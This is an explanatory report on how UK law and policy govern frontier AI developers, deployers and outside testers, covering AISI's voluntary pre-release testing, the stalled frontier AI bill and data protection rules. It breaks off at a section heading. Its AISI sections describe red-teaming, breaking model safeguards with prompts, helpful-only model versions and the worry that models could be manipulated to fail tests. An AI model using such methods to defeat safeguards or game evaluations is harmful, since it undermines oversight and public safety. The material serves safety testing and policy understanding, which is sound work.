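# UK regulation of frontier AI: what the law requires of developers, deployers and outside testers

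## How UK law reaches a company that builds or uses AI

The United Kingdom has no general Act of Parliament on artificial intelligence (AI). Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a lawyers' guide, explains that older frameworks, such as data protection and intellectual property law, govern AI systems instead. In a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister responsible for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that data protection, competition, equality and sector rules already apply, and that the government wants to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, financial rules cover a bank's AI and medical rules cover a hospital's.

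Regulation by sector works less well at the start of the supply chain, where a few companies train frontier AI, the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same model may be used by a bank and on a teenager's phone, and no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. UK statute has no settled definition of frontier AI. Frontier AI developers let the British state test their models under voluntary agreements.

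### A developer, a deployer and a tester

Suppose a company in California trains a large language model and sells access to it in Britain. A mortgage broker in Leeds builds an advice chatbot on the model and puts it on its website. A small firm in London tests the same model to see whether it will help a user break into a computer network.

The Californian company is the developer, meaning a company that trains a model or makes it available to others. The broker is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own service or operations. The London firm carries out an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Because the London firm is not the developer, its work also counts as third-party testing, which includes testing by state institutes and non-profits.

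The Californian company is both a developer and a deployer if it also runs its own chatbot for British consumers. These labels do not determine who owes a legal duty, because most UK statutes classify companies differently. Data protection law places its main duties on a "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and some on a "processor" that handles the data on the controller's behalf. Consumer law applies to "traders", and the Online Safety Act 2023 applies to providers of certain internet services. A lawyer advising any of the three firms would therefore ask what the firm does, and with whose data or money, before asking about AI.

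### Which rules bind, and whom

Acts of Parliament bind everyone they cover. Depending on the Act, a regulator may impose a fine, a prosecutor may bring a criminal case, or an injured person may sue.

Secondary legislation has the same force as an Act. Ministers make it, usually as regulations, under a power that an Act gives them. A court can strike it down if they exceed that power. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but can almost never amend them. Some Acts do little until ministers use such a power. In 2023, for example, Parliament let the financial regulators investigate outside firms on which the financial system depends, including AI and cloud providers, but left ministers to choose the firms. Ministers had chosen none by January 2026, according to CoinGeek's *UK's AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems* (2026),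 an account of a parliamentary report on AI in finance.

A statutory code is a document that an Act requires or allows a public body to write, and its force depends on the Act. A service that follows Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act counts as having met the duties they cover, though it may choose other means and justify them. Courts must take the data protection regulator's statutory codes into account where they are relevant. Ordinary guidance is weaker: it sets out how a regulator reads the law, and a firm may disagree, at the risk of having to defend its reading later. (The financial regulator also makes rules, which do bind the firms it authorises. Its guidance does not.)

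Contracts bind the parties who agree to them. They may matter more to the London tester than any statute, because the developer's terms of use can forbid the probing that a safety test requires. The developer can also close the tester's account without going to court. Voluntary commitments have the least legal force. A developer that breaks one may face bad publicity and a minister's displeasure, but no regulator can fine it for doing so.

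| Layer | Who can enforce it | Developer in California | Deployer in Leeds | Tester in London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Regulators, prosecutors, courts, sometimes individuals | Data protection law, if it handles data on people in Britain; consumer law, if it sells to them | Data protection, consumer, equality and financial services law | Computer misuse and other criminal law; data protection law, if tests use personal data |
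| Secondary legislation | As the parent Act provides | Only where regulations cover its kind of service | Detailed financial rules | No regulations specific to AI testing |
| Statutory codes | Regulators and courts, through the parent Act | Ofcom's codes, if it runs a service within the Online Safety Act | Data protection codes | Data protection codes, if tests use personal data |
| Guidance | Nobody directly | Regulators' views on training and data | Regulators' views on advice, fairness and automated decisions | Regulators' views on data used in tests |
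| Contracts | The parties | Its own terms of sale; any testing agreement | The developer's terms | The developer's terms or a testing agreement |
| Voluntary commitments | Nobody in law | Early access for state testers | Industry pledges, if it has signed any | Professional standards, if it has adopted any |

The burden falls most heavily on the deployer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, objected to this in September 2026. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee argued that UK law applies to AI mainly at the point of deployment, which leaves responsibility with a system's users and not its designers. It added that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release they consider too dangerous. This claim holds for general-purpose models but is too broad for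 medical devices, which must meet legal requirements before anyone may sell them. The Information Commissioner's Office was less worried, and told the same inquiry that it did not think the challenges to privacy and data protection "insurmountable under the current legislation", as Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) reports. The two positions are compatible, since the regulator was speaking of its own field and the committee of every harm an AI system might do.

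The law mostly limits what the tester may do. No general rule entitles the London firm to see the model. In 2026 the House of Commons business committee heard that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026).

### The regulators

At least 13 UK regulators have some remit over AI and none has AI as its sole subject, by Computer Weekly's count. Five of them recur in what follows:

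- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law.
- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law and much of consumer law.
- Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and, under the Online Safety Act, many online services.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.
- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including software that counts as a device.

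Three of these regulators could contact the Leeds broker about one chatbot: the ICO about customers' data, the FCA about the quality of the mortgage advice, and the CMA about misleading claims on the website. To limit the overlap, the ICO, CMA, Ofcom and FCA meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Law firm Lewis Silkin's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026) describes it as a voluntary body dating from 2020. The forum can coordinate its members' work but has no powers over companies.

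### Where AI policy sits since July 2026

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AI policy from 2023 to July 2026, and official papers from that period carry its name. Andy Burnham abolished the department within days of becoming prime minister. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government's fact sheet, sets out where the department's work went. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Online safety moved to the culture department, and science to an enlarged business department.

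The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government but is not a regulator. Ministers founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*) and relies on developers' goodwill. No Act of Parliament establishes AISI or sets out its duties and powers. In the reorganisation, a minister announced AISI's move in a written statement to Parliament, along with a long list of other transfers, and the changes were to take effect the same day where possible (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). Ministers could close AISI in much the same way, whereas they would need legislation to abolish Ofcom, which exists by Act of Parliament.

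The government has built a new set of offices around AISI. An AI Taskforce directs AI strategy from the centre of government. Its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports to the prime minister, and Narayan, who now attends Cabinet, leads its work, according to the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Narayan holds the AI post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). These bodies set policy but cannot fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model.

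### How a bill becomes law

A new duty on developers would normally need an Act, which starts as a bill in either the Commons or the Lords. First reading is a formality. At second reading, members debate the bill's purpose and may vote on it. A committee then examines the text clause by clause, the whole House considers further changes at report stage, and third reading completes the bill's passage through that House. The bill then repeats these stages in the other House. If the two Houses disagree about the wording, they send the bill back and forth until they agree on one text, which is known as ping-pong. The King then gives Royal Assent, but many provisions still have no effect until ministers make regulations to bring them into force.

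A bill needs parliamentary time as much as it needs votes. Each session of Parliament opens with a King's Speech listing the government's planned bills, and a bill that has not passed by the end of the session usually dies unless the House agrees to carry it over. The current session began in May 2026, and the next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Ministers can still introduce a bill that was not in the speech, but they have to find parliamentary time for it.

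The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would have set up an AI Authority. It reached the Lords in March 2025 and never got past first reading, according to *UK AI regulation* (2026), an overview by the law firm RPC. It was a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a member who is not a minister, and such bills seldom become law without government support.

A quicker route is to amend a bill already before Parliament. Any member of either House can propose an amendment, and once it is in the Act its legal effect is the same whoever wrote it. Government amendments are more likely to pass because they have the support of ministers, official drafters and normally a Commons majority. A backbench amendment, from a member who holds no government post, will probably fail, or its sponsor will withdraw it after getting the minister to answer the point on the record. Sometimes the minister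 promises to return with a government version, which may be what the sponsor wanted. The government is more likely to be defeated in the Lords, where it has no majority, but the Commons can reverse those defeats.

In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. The amendment would commit ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services, but would not itself extend the rules to them.

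Select committees are groups of members, mostly backbenchers, who examine a department or a subject, question witnesses and publish recommendations. They cannot change the law or compel ministers to act, but they can put awkward evidence on the public record and draft the outline of a law that a later government may adopt. By convention, the government's reply is normally due within two months. Its reply to the human rights committee's report on AI was due by 14 November 2026 (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026). The date passed without any commitments from the government, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026).

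### When the company is abroad

*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Britain is home to no major AI developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. The Californian company in the example is therefore typical, and UK law can still apply to it because Parliament can base a duty on a link with the United Kingdom. Data protection law covers an overseas company if it offers goods or services to people in the UK or monitors their behaviour here, and the Online Safety Act covers foreign services that have enough British users or target the British market.

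Collecting a fine from a foreign company is harder. A regulator can pursue the company's British subsidiary, bank account or customers. If it has none, the regulator may need help from a foreign court, and courts commonly refuse to enforce another state's penalties. Arguments over jurisdiction can also take years. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million for gathering images of people in Britain from the internet. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it found that the law did not cover Clearview's work for foreign police and security bodies. A higher tribunal sided with the ICO on that point in October 2025.

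Large AI developers are easier for UK law to reach than Clearview, because most of them have London offices and paying British customers. But unlike a water company, they can keep a model off the British market, or away from British testers, which leaves most UK rules with little to apply to. Narayan acknowledged this weakness in an October 2026 speech. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026), Narayan said that much of the technology that will shape the country's economy and security comes from abroad, and that the state's ability to control it is a question of "democratic power".

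## 2023 to mid-2026: voluntary testing and a promised law

### The white paper of March 2023

Britain's reliance on existing regulators became formal policy in March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a statement of policy on which ministers invite comment before they decide whether to legislate. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out five principles for the development and use of AI:

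- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision and obtain a remedy

The principles were not legally binding. Ministers asked each regulator to apply them in its own field using its existing powers, and said they would not create an AI regulator. They wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the same model poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice. A central team in government would watch for risks that no regulator covered.

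Ministers proposed one legal duty, which would have required regulators to "have due regard" to the principles but placed no new obligations on companies. The government planned to introduce it only when parliamentary time allowed, and to drop it if the voluntary version worked. No government has introduced it since.

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses. But businesses had told the government that the lack of common AI rules left them uncertain and could hold back innovation. Ministers hoped that shared principles would reduce the uncertainty without adding burdens. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes Britain's overall approach as less cautious than the European Union's but more willing to address risks than that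 of the United States.

The plan suited a hospital's diagnostic software better than a model that anyone can use for almost anything. The government accepted this in February 2024 in its reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which has the same main title as the white paper. In its fictional example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that a British supplier built on a foreign company's model. The model was trained on biased hiring data, and the tool rejects a qualified woman. The accountancy firm would commonly be liable, and the supplier might sometimes be. The foreign developer, which was best placed to prevent the bias, could escape liability altogether. The law firm DAC Beachcroft noted the government's concession that existing rules cover highly capable general-purpose models least, even though these may be among the most dangerous.

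Ministers then outlined a possible law for the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They suggested deciding which models it covered by combining the computing power used in training ("compute") with scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers might have to disclose information about training data, manage risks and meet corporate governance standards. The government also saw growing agreement on the need to explore testing models before release.

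The government would legislate only if existing safeguards were inadequate and existing legal powers insufficient. Ministers would also have to doubt that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary commitments effectively, and be confident that binding rules would cut risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. One important company's failure to cooperate would be enough to meet the condition on voluntary commitments.

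### Bletchley, Seoul and the agreements with developers

Voluntary access to models began as a political promise. In June 2023 Sunak told London Tech Week that leading AI companies had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, the New Statesman reported. The government had already announced a £100 million taskforce to do this research.

Sunak explained the choice of testing over legislation in a speech that October, a few days before Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, so the state needed its own expertise. He also doubted that Parliament could write sensible laws for a technology that nobody yet fully understood. He announced the new AI Safety Institute in the same speech, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety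 Summit*.

At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI and the need to cooperate. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the group agreed, is vaguer than later accounts suggest. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models before and after release. No company undertook to hand over a particular model or to meet a deadline. The statement gave governments a growing role in testing models "developed within their countries", which in Britain's case meant little beyond Google DeepMind's models.

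Others described a firmer commitment. The February 2024 reply said that leading companies had pledged "priority access" to AISI. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised access before release, under voluntary commitments that predated the summit. If so, the promise was separate from the published statement, and that separation became awkward once MPs began asking which companies had broken the promise.

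The new AI Safety Institute (AISI) took over from the taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and gave two main reasons for the state to test models. First, most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for some threats to national security. AISI would also do research and pass information between companies, regulators and other governments, again on a voluntary basis.

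The companies made more detailed promises at the next summit, which Britain hosted with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), among them Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each agreed to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training
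- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- stop developing or releasing a model if it could not do so
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025

More companies had joined by that February, according to the UK government's official page for the document, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The promise to stop is the strongest in any of these agreements, but each company sets its own thresholds, with outside advice "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them.

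The Seoul text contains much less about outside testing. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, "if at all". They should share sensitive details with their "home governments", meaning the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for most of the important signatories is the United States. A private tester, such as the London firm in the earlier example, gets only a general promise that companies will encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

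Britain then signed separate memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Anthropic memorandum, signed in February 2025, mainly concerned public services, according to ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, signed in July 2025, says cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is more definite, stating that the company will provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". It runs for 36 months from December 2025.

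The OpenAI and Google DeepMind memoranda both state that they are voluntary and not legally binding. The DeepMind memorandum leaves out the details that matter most to a tester, such as how long before a model's release AISI gets access and which version it receives. Both memoranda allow for separate binding agreements, so an unpublished contract could cover these points.

### How AISI tests a model

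AISI cannot test every model, so it chooses which ones to test. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explains that AISI estimates how likely a model is to have harmful capabilities, based on the compute used to train it and how widely available it will be. Models that anyone can download are also eligible.

AISI then has to obtain more access than the public chatbot will provide. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote after about a year of testing, asks for a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. AISI also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to do so, and its refusals could fail after release. Testing the model with and without its safeguards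 lets AISI measure its capabilities separately from how well the safeguards work. AISI also asks for the developer's own test results and regular discussions with its engineers. Developers do not have to grant any of these requests.

AISI staff do much of the work before the model arrives. They write the tests, decide how to score them and outline the report, a practice known as preregistration. This saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder to adjust the method to suit the results. AISI gives each main company and each pre-release exercise a code name, and restricts information to named groups of staff.

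The tests cover whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, whether it can act without supervision, how it affects individuals and society, and how strong its safeguards are. In automated tests, the model answers many questions, and a second model marks the answers using experts' guidelines. Other tests give the model software tools and a task, such as finding hidden text in a computer system. In red-teaming, specialists try to draw out dangerous abilities or defeat the safeguards. Human uplift studies measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

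AISI described three tiers of testing, each more demanding than the last, as the arrangement it was working towards:

| Tier | When AISI would use it | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | For a quick check across many subjects | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting |
| Standard | When light tests suggest a relevant increase in capability | Hand-crafted prompts, new attacks on safeguards, some red-teaming | One to two weeks |
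| Elevated | After a large jump in capability or worrying standard results | Full red-teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

How much testers can learn therefore depends on how early they get the model. A developer that provides a model ten days before launch leaves time only for the light tier, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but in its first year it did not know how similar the two would need to be.

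In early published work, AISI researchers put 101 microbiology questions to language models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. In work with the company Faculty AI, they found that users could break one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. In another test, a model gave career advice to a teenager interested in French and history. It recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when told the parents were affluent, and 13% when told they were less affluent.

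A poor score does not prove that a model is harmless, because a determined attacker may find better prompts or tools than the testers did. AISI also mentioned the concern that future systems might be manipulated to fail particular tests. In November 2024, AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* said that the institute's results were not "government safety certificates".

AISI gives its findings to the developer, ideally before the model's release, but does not guarantee that they are accurate. The developer may not see everything, and AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. It has also asked developers to promise not to log what testers type. In its first year, AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might affect national security. It may also share results with ministers, regulators and other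 governments where it considers this safe and appropriate. It publishes a selection, leaving out commercial secrets and sensitive material.

If the results are bad, the developer has no legal duty to act on them, whether by changing the model, postponing its launch or warning customers. The February 2024 reply said that AISI would, "where appropriate", discuss safety measures with the developer and work with the rest of government and with regulators. But a regulator would have few powers over a dangerous general-purpose model before somebody put it on the market. A company's Seoul framework may commit it to stop, but AISI cannot enforce the framework.

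Developers have nevertheless acted on AISI's findings. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI repeatedly tried to defeat the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its products, policy enforcement and filter training in response. Companies have commercial reasons to fix such flaws even without a law, but those reasons would carry less weight if the remedy were to cancel a launch.

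### Which developers gave access

In February 2024, AISI's chair announced that testing before release had begun (Hogarth, 2024). That spring the news site Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not taking part. According to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, only Google DeepMind had shared models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public.

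The Commons science committee came to a similar conclusion before the 2024 election. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models for the testing that ministers had meant to be central to its work. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, and described refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. A breach would be hard to prove from the agreement's published wording. In May 2024, AISI wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing before release. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a company can negotiate in good faith for months and still launch a model before the testers see it.

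Access improved that summer. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had worked with AISI to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports. By November AISI had evaluated 16 models, but it tested models both before and after release and did not give separate totals. In December it published results on OpenAI's o1, which it had tested before release with its American counterpart, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* from NIST, the American standards agency.

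By 2025 some companies were offering much of what AISI had asked for. For the testing of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplied helpful-only versions and let testers read the safety monitor's reasoning. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the arrangement as voluntary.

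In August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same access, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation* (2026). Within weeks, Anthropic was withholding a new model from all organisations outside the United States.

### The promised law, 2024 to 2026

Before the July 2024 general election, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This was close to the law that the Conservatives had outlined in February, but without the list of conditions. In the King's Speech that month, the new Labour government said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI, so ministers had not reserved parliamentary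 time for it.

The government's plans for a law became more specific in November 2024. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would bring in the law within the next year. It would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing before release legally binding. AISI said that month that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which would give it more independence and give developers a clearer idea of how they should work with it.

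In January 2025 Keir Starmer, the prime minister, released an AI Opportunities Action Plan that focused on growth and gave little space to safety. In February the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at the Paris AI summit, and Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the summit's declaration. That month, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill until at least the summer to please the Trump administration.

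AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The change did not affect its powers, and its founding paper had already covered security as well as safety, though some observers read the new name as a turn away from caution. The change did narrow the institute's agenda, as the government said that it would not focus on bias, the subject of the careers test a year earlier.

The next target dates also passed. Ministers repeated the promise at London Tech Week in June 2025, but by September they did not appear to have published even a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary that month when he moved to the business department.

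Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, tried to pass a law without the government's backing. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, the private member's bill that stalled in March 2025, would have written the white paper's principles into law and created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps in their responsibilities. The bill also provided for regulations requiring businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to let accredited outsiders audit their systems. This requirement would have covered the Leeds mortgage broker as well as the Californian developer, whereas Labour's promise concerned only a few developers. An earlier version passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the election.

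The King's Speech of May 2026 included no frontier AI bill. Mondaq reported in September that there had been no progress towards one since Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. On 18 September The Guardian reported that ministers had explored compulsory testing of models before launch, but that the work had lapsed. If that is right, the government did consider the central duty that Kyle promised in 2024.

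Narayan has not ruled out a law. He told Reuters in August 2026 that the government would look at regulation to force testing if that became the right way to protect the public, but that he did not want to obsess "only with the mechanism". At the Labour Party conference in late September, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

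### Arguments for waiting and for legislating

Ministers of both parties have argued that strict rules would cost Britain growth. In February 2024 Baroness Stowell, then chair of the Lords communications committee, warned that the country must not miss "a potential AI goldrush" (ITPro, *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*). Kyle told a City audience in September 2025 that AI could cut red tape and make Britain the most attractive home for fast-growing technology firms. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that found taking five years longer to roll out AI could cost more than £150 billion.

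That figure concerns how quickly the whole economy adopts AI. A testing law for a handful of developers would have a comparable effect only if it kept their models off the British market for years, or persuaded them to invest elsewhere. Waiting also hurts businesses, because companies find it harder to plan when they do not know what the rules will be. Firms told the government this in 2023, and City AM noted it again in 2025.

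Sunak argued that lawmakers did not yet understand the technology, and his government added that binding measures could quickly go out of date. This is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards into an Act, but a weaker one against a duty to give testers access, because that duty does not depend on knowing in advance what they will find. Ministers could also have used secondary legislation to update the thresholds in the February 2024 reply, which were meant to change as models improved.

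Relations with the United States may be the strongest practical reason for delay. The most important developers are American, and the Trump administration opposes most restrictions on them. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (quoted in the Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology that the two countries signed in September 2025, published by the White House, commits them to closer work between AISI and its American counterpart. A British law aimed at American companies could endanger that cooperation and AISI's early access to models.

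Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, worried that ministers were giving too much weight to American opinion. In March 2025 she said her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether ministers were holding back the bill in response to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said at the time that it still intended to legislate.

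Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, objected to the delay. He told City AM in 2025 that leading scientists and the heads of AI companies had warned that AI could cause human extinction, and that "every delay puts us all at risk". His argument depends on how likely extinction is, which experts dispute, and on whether a British law would change how American companies build their models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a point that does not depend on the risk of extinction. He said that pressures inside AI companies work against clear discussion of dangers. If he is right, a company's own account of its model is a poor substitute for an independent test.

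YouGov polling suggests that the public would support a law. Nearly four in five people wanted a UK AI regulator, three-quarters wanted AISI to have statutory powers, and 96% wanted audits of powerful systems. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. These questions measure support in principle, but not what people would give up in return, such as early access to a new model.

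The Conservative government had itself made much of the case against relying on voluntary agreements in its February 2024 reply. It said that competition between companies was intense and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. It expected voluntary arrangements to become much harder to manage as more firms learned to build highly capable models. Computer Weekly reported that the government also said countries would want binding measures if "the exponential growth of AI capabilities" continued and voluntary measures came to look "incommensurate to the risk".

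Narayan replied at the September 2026 party conference that building a frontier language model in Britain was already illegal because of copyright. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said this overstated English law, under which a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim but training itself is not banned. Copyright law also does not require anyone to test a model that a company has trained in California and sells in Leeds.

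## 2025 to 2026: data protection and copyright rules for training, testing and automated decisions

Ministers kept putting off a frontier AI law, but in June 2025 Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which loosened the rules on automated decisions about people and gave the data protection regulator, the ICO, stronger powers of investigation. It made these changes by amending two older laws, the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. The UK GDPR contains most of the duties and is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. The 2018 Act adds exemptions, separate rules for the police and intelligence services, and the ICO's powers.

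Both laws apply to AI whenever a company "processes" personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Processing covers nearly anything a company can do with the data, including collecting it for training, typing it into a prompt and storing the model's answer.

### Training and testing on personal data

Text from the web is full of personal data, from footballers' salaries to strangers' accounts of their illnesses. A developer that trains on it needs a lawful basis, which is one of the reasons the UK GDPR accepts for using personal data. Consent is one such reason, but no developer can ask everybody who has ever posted online. In December 2024, after consulting on generative AI, the ICO concluded that "legitimate interests" was the only basis available for training on scraped data, given how developers worked at the time. To rely on it, a developer has to pass a three-step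 test:

1. **Purpose.** The developer identifies a specific, lawful interest. Building a product to sell can count.
2. **Necessity.** The developer shows that it needs this data and could not reasonably achieve the same purpose in a less intrusive way. The ICO noted in 2024 that some publishers collect data openly and license it, so a developer must be able to explain why it scraped instead.
3. **Balance.** The developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data, including what they would reasonably expect. Someone who asked for help on a medical forum in 2009 did not expect to train a chatbot, and probably does not know that it happened.

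The developer carries out this assessment itself and does not have to send it to the ICO unless asked. The developer needs a further justification to use special category data, which covers health, ethnicity, religion, sexuality, political opinions, trade union membership and a few other subjects. One such justification is that people made the information public themselves, but a scraper also collects what others have written about them.

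The 2025 Act lets a company use personal data for five purposes, called "recognised legitimate interests", without weighing its interests against those of the people the data is about, as A&O Shearman's *Key data protection changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains. Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 come into force* gives detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people as examples. Training a general-purpose model is not one of the five purposes.

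Outside testers need a lawful basis too. If the London testing firm checks whether a model will reveal real people's home addresses, it is processing those addresses, and it would do better to use invented people where it can. The rules on research may help, because they give researchers who put safeguards in place more freedom to reuse data. In November 2026 the Society for Computers & Law (SCL) reported on updated ICO guidance under which "scientific research" includes privately funded and commercial work that can reasonably be described as scientific.

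### Who is responsible when a deployer uses a developer's model

A company can be a controller for one use of data and a processor for another. The Californian developer decides what to train its model on, so it is the controller for training. When the Leeds mortgage broker sends customers' questions to the model, the broker is normally the controller because it decides why and how to use them. The developer runs the model on the broker's instructions, so it is normally the processor. The two need a written contract that limits the developer to those instructions and requires it to keep the data secure.

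If the developer also keeps the questions to improve its next model, it is using them for its own purposes, so it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own lawful basis. Calling the developer a processor in the contract does not change this, because the test is who actually makes the decisions about the data.

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks and act on other systems with little human supervision. An agent that books a holiday might pass a traveller's passport details through the model's developer, the company that built the agent, a search tool and an airline. In a January 2026 report, the ICO recognised that controller and processor responsibilities are harder to divide when several providers contribute to an agent, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The ICO also warned that organisations adopting agents share responsibility with those that develop them, according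 to Turner's *New ICO Report Urges Caution on Agentic AI*. Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) advises both groups to document their compliance and check it against the ICO's report.

### The impact assessment

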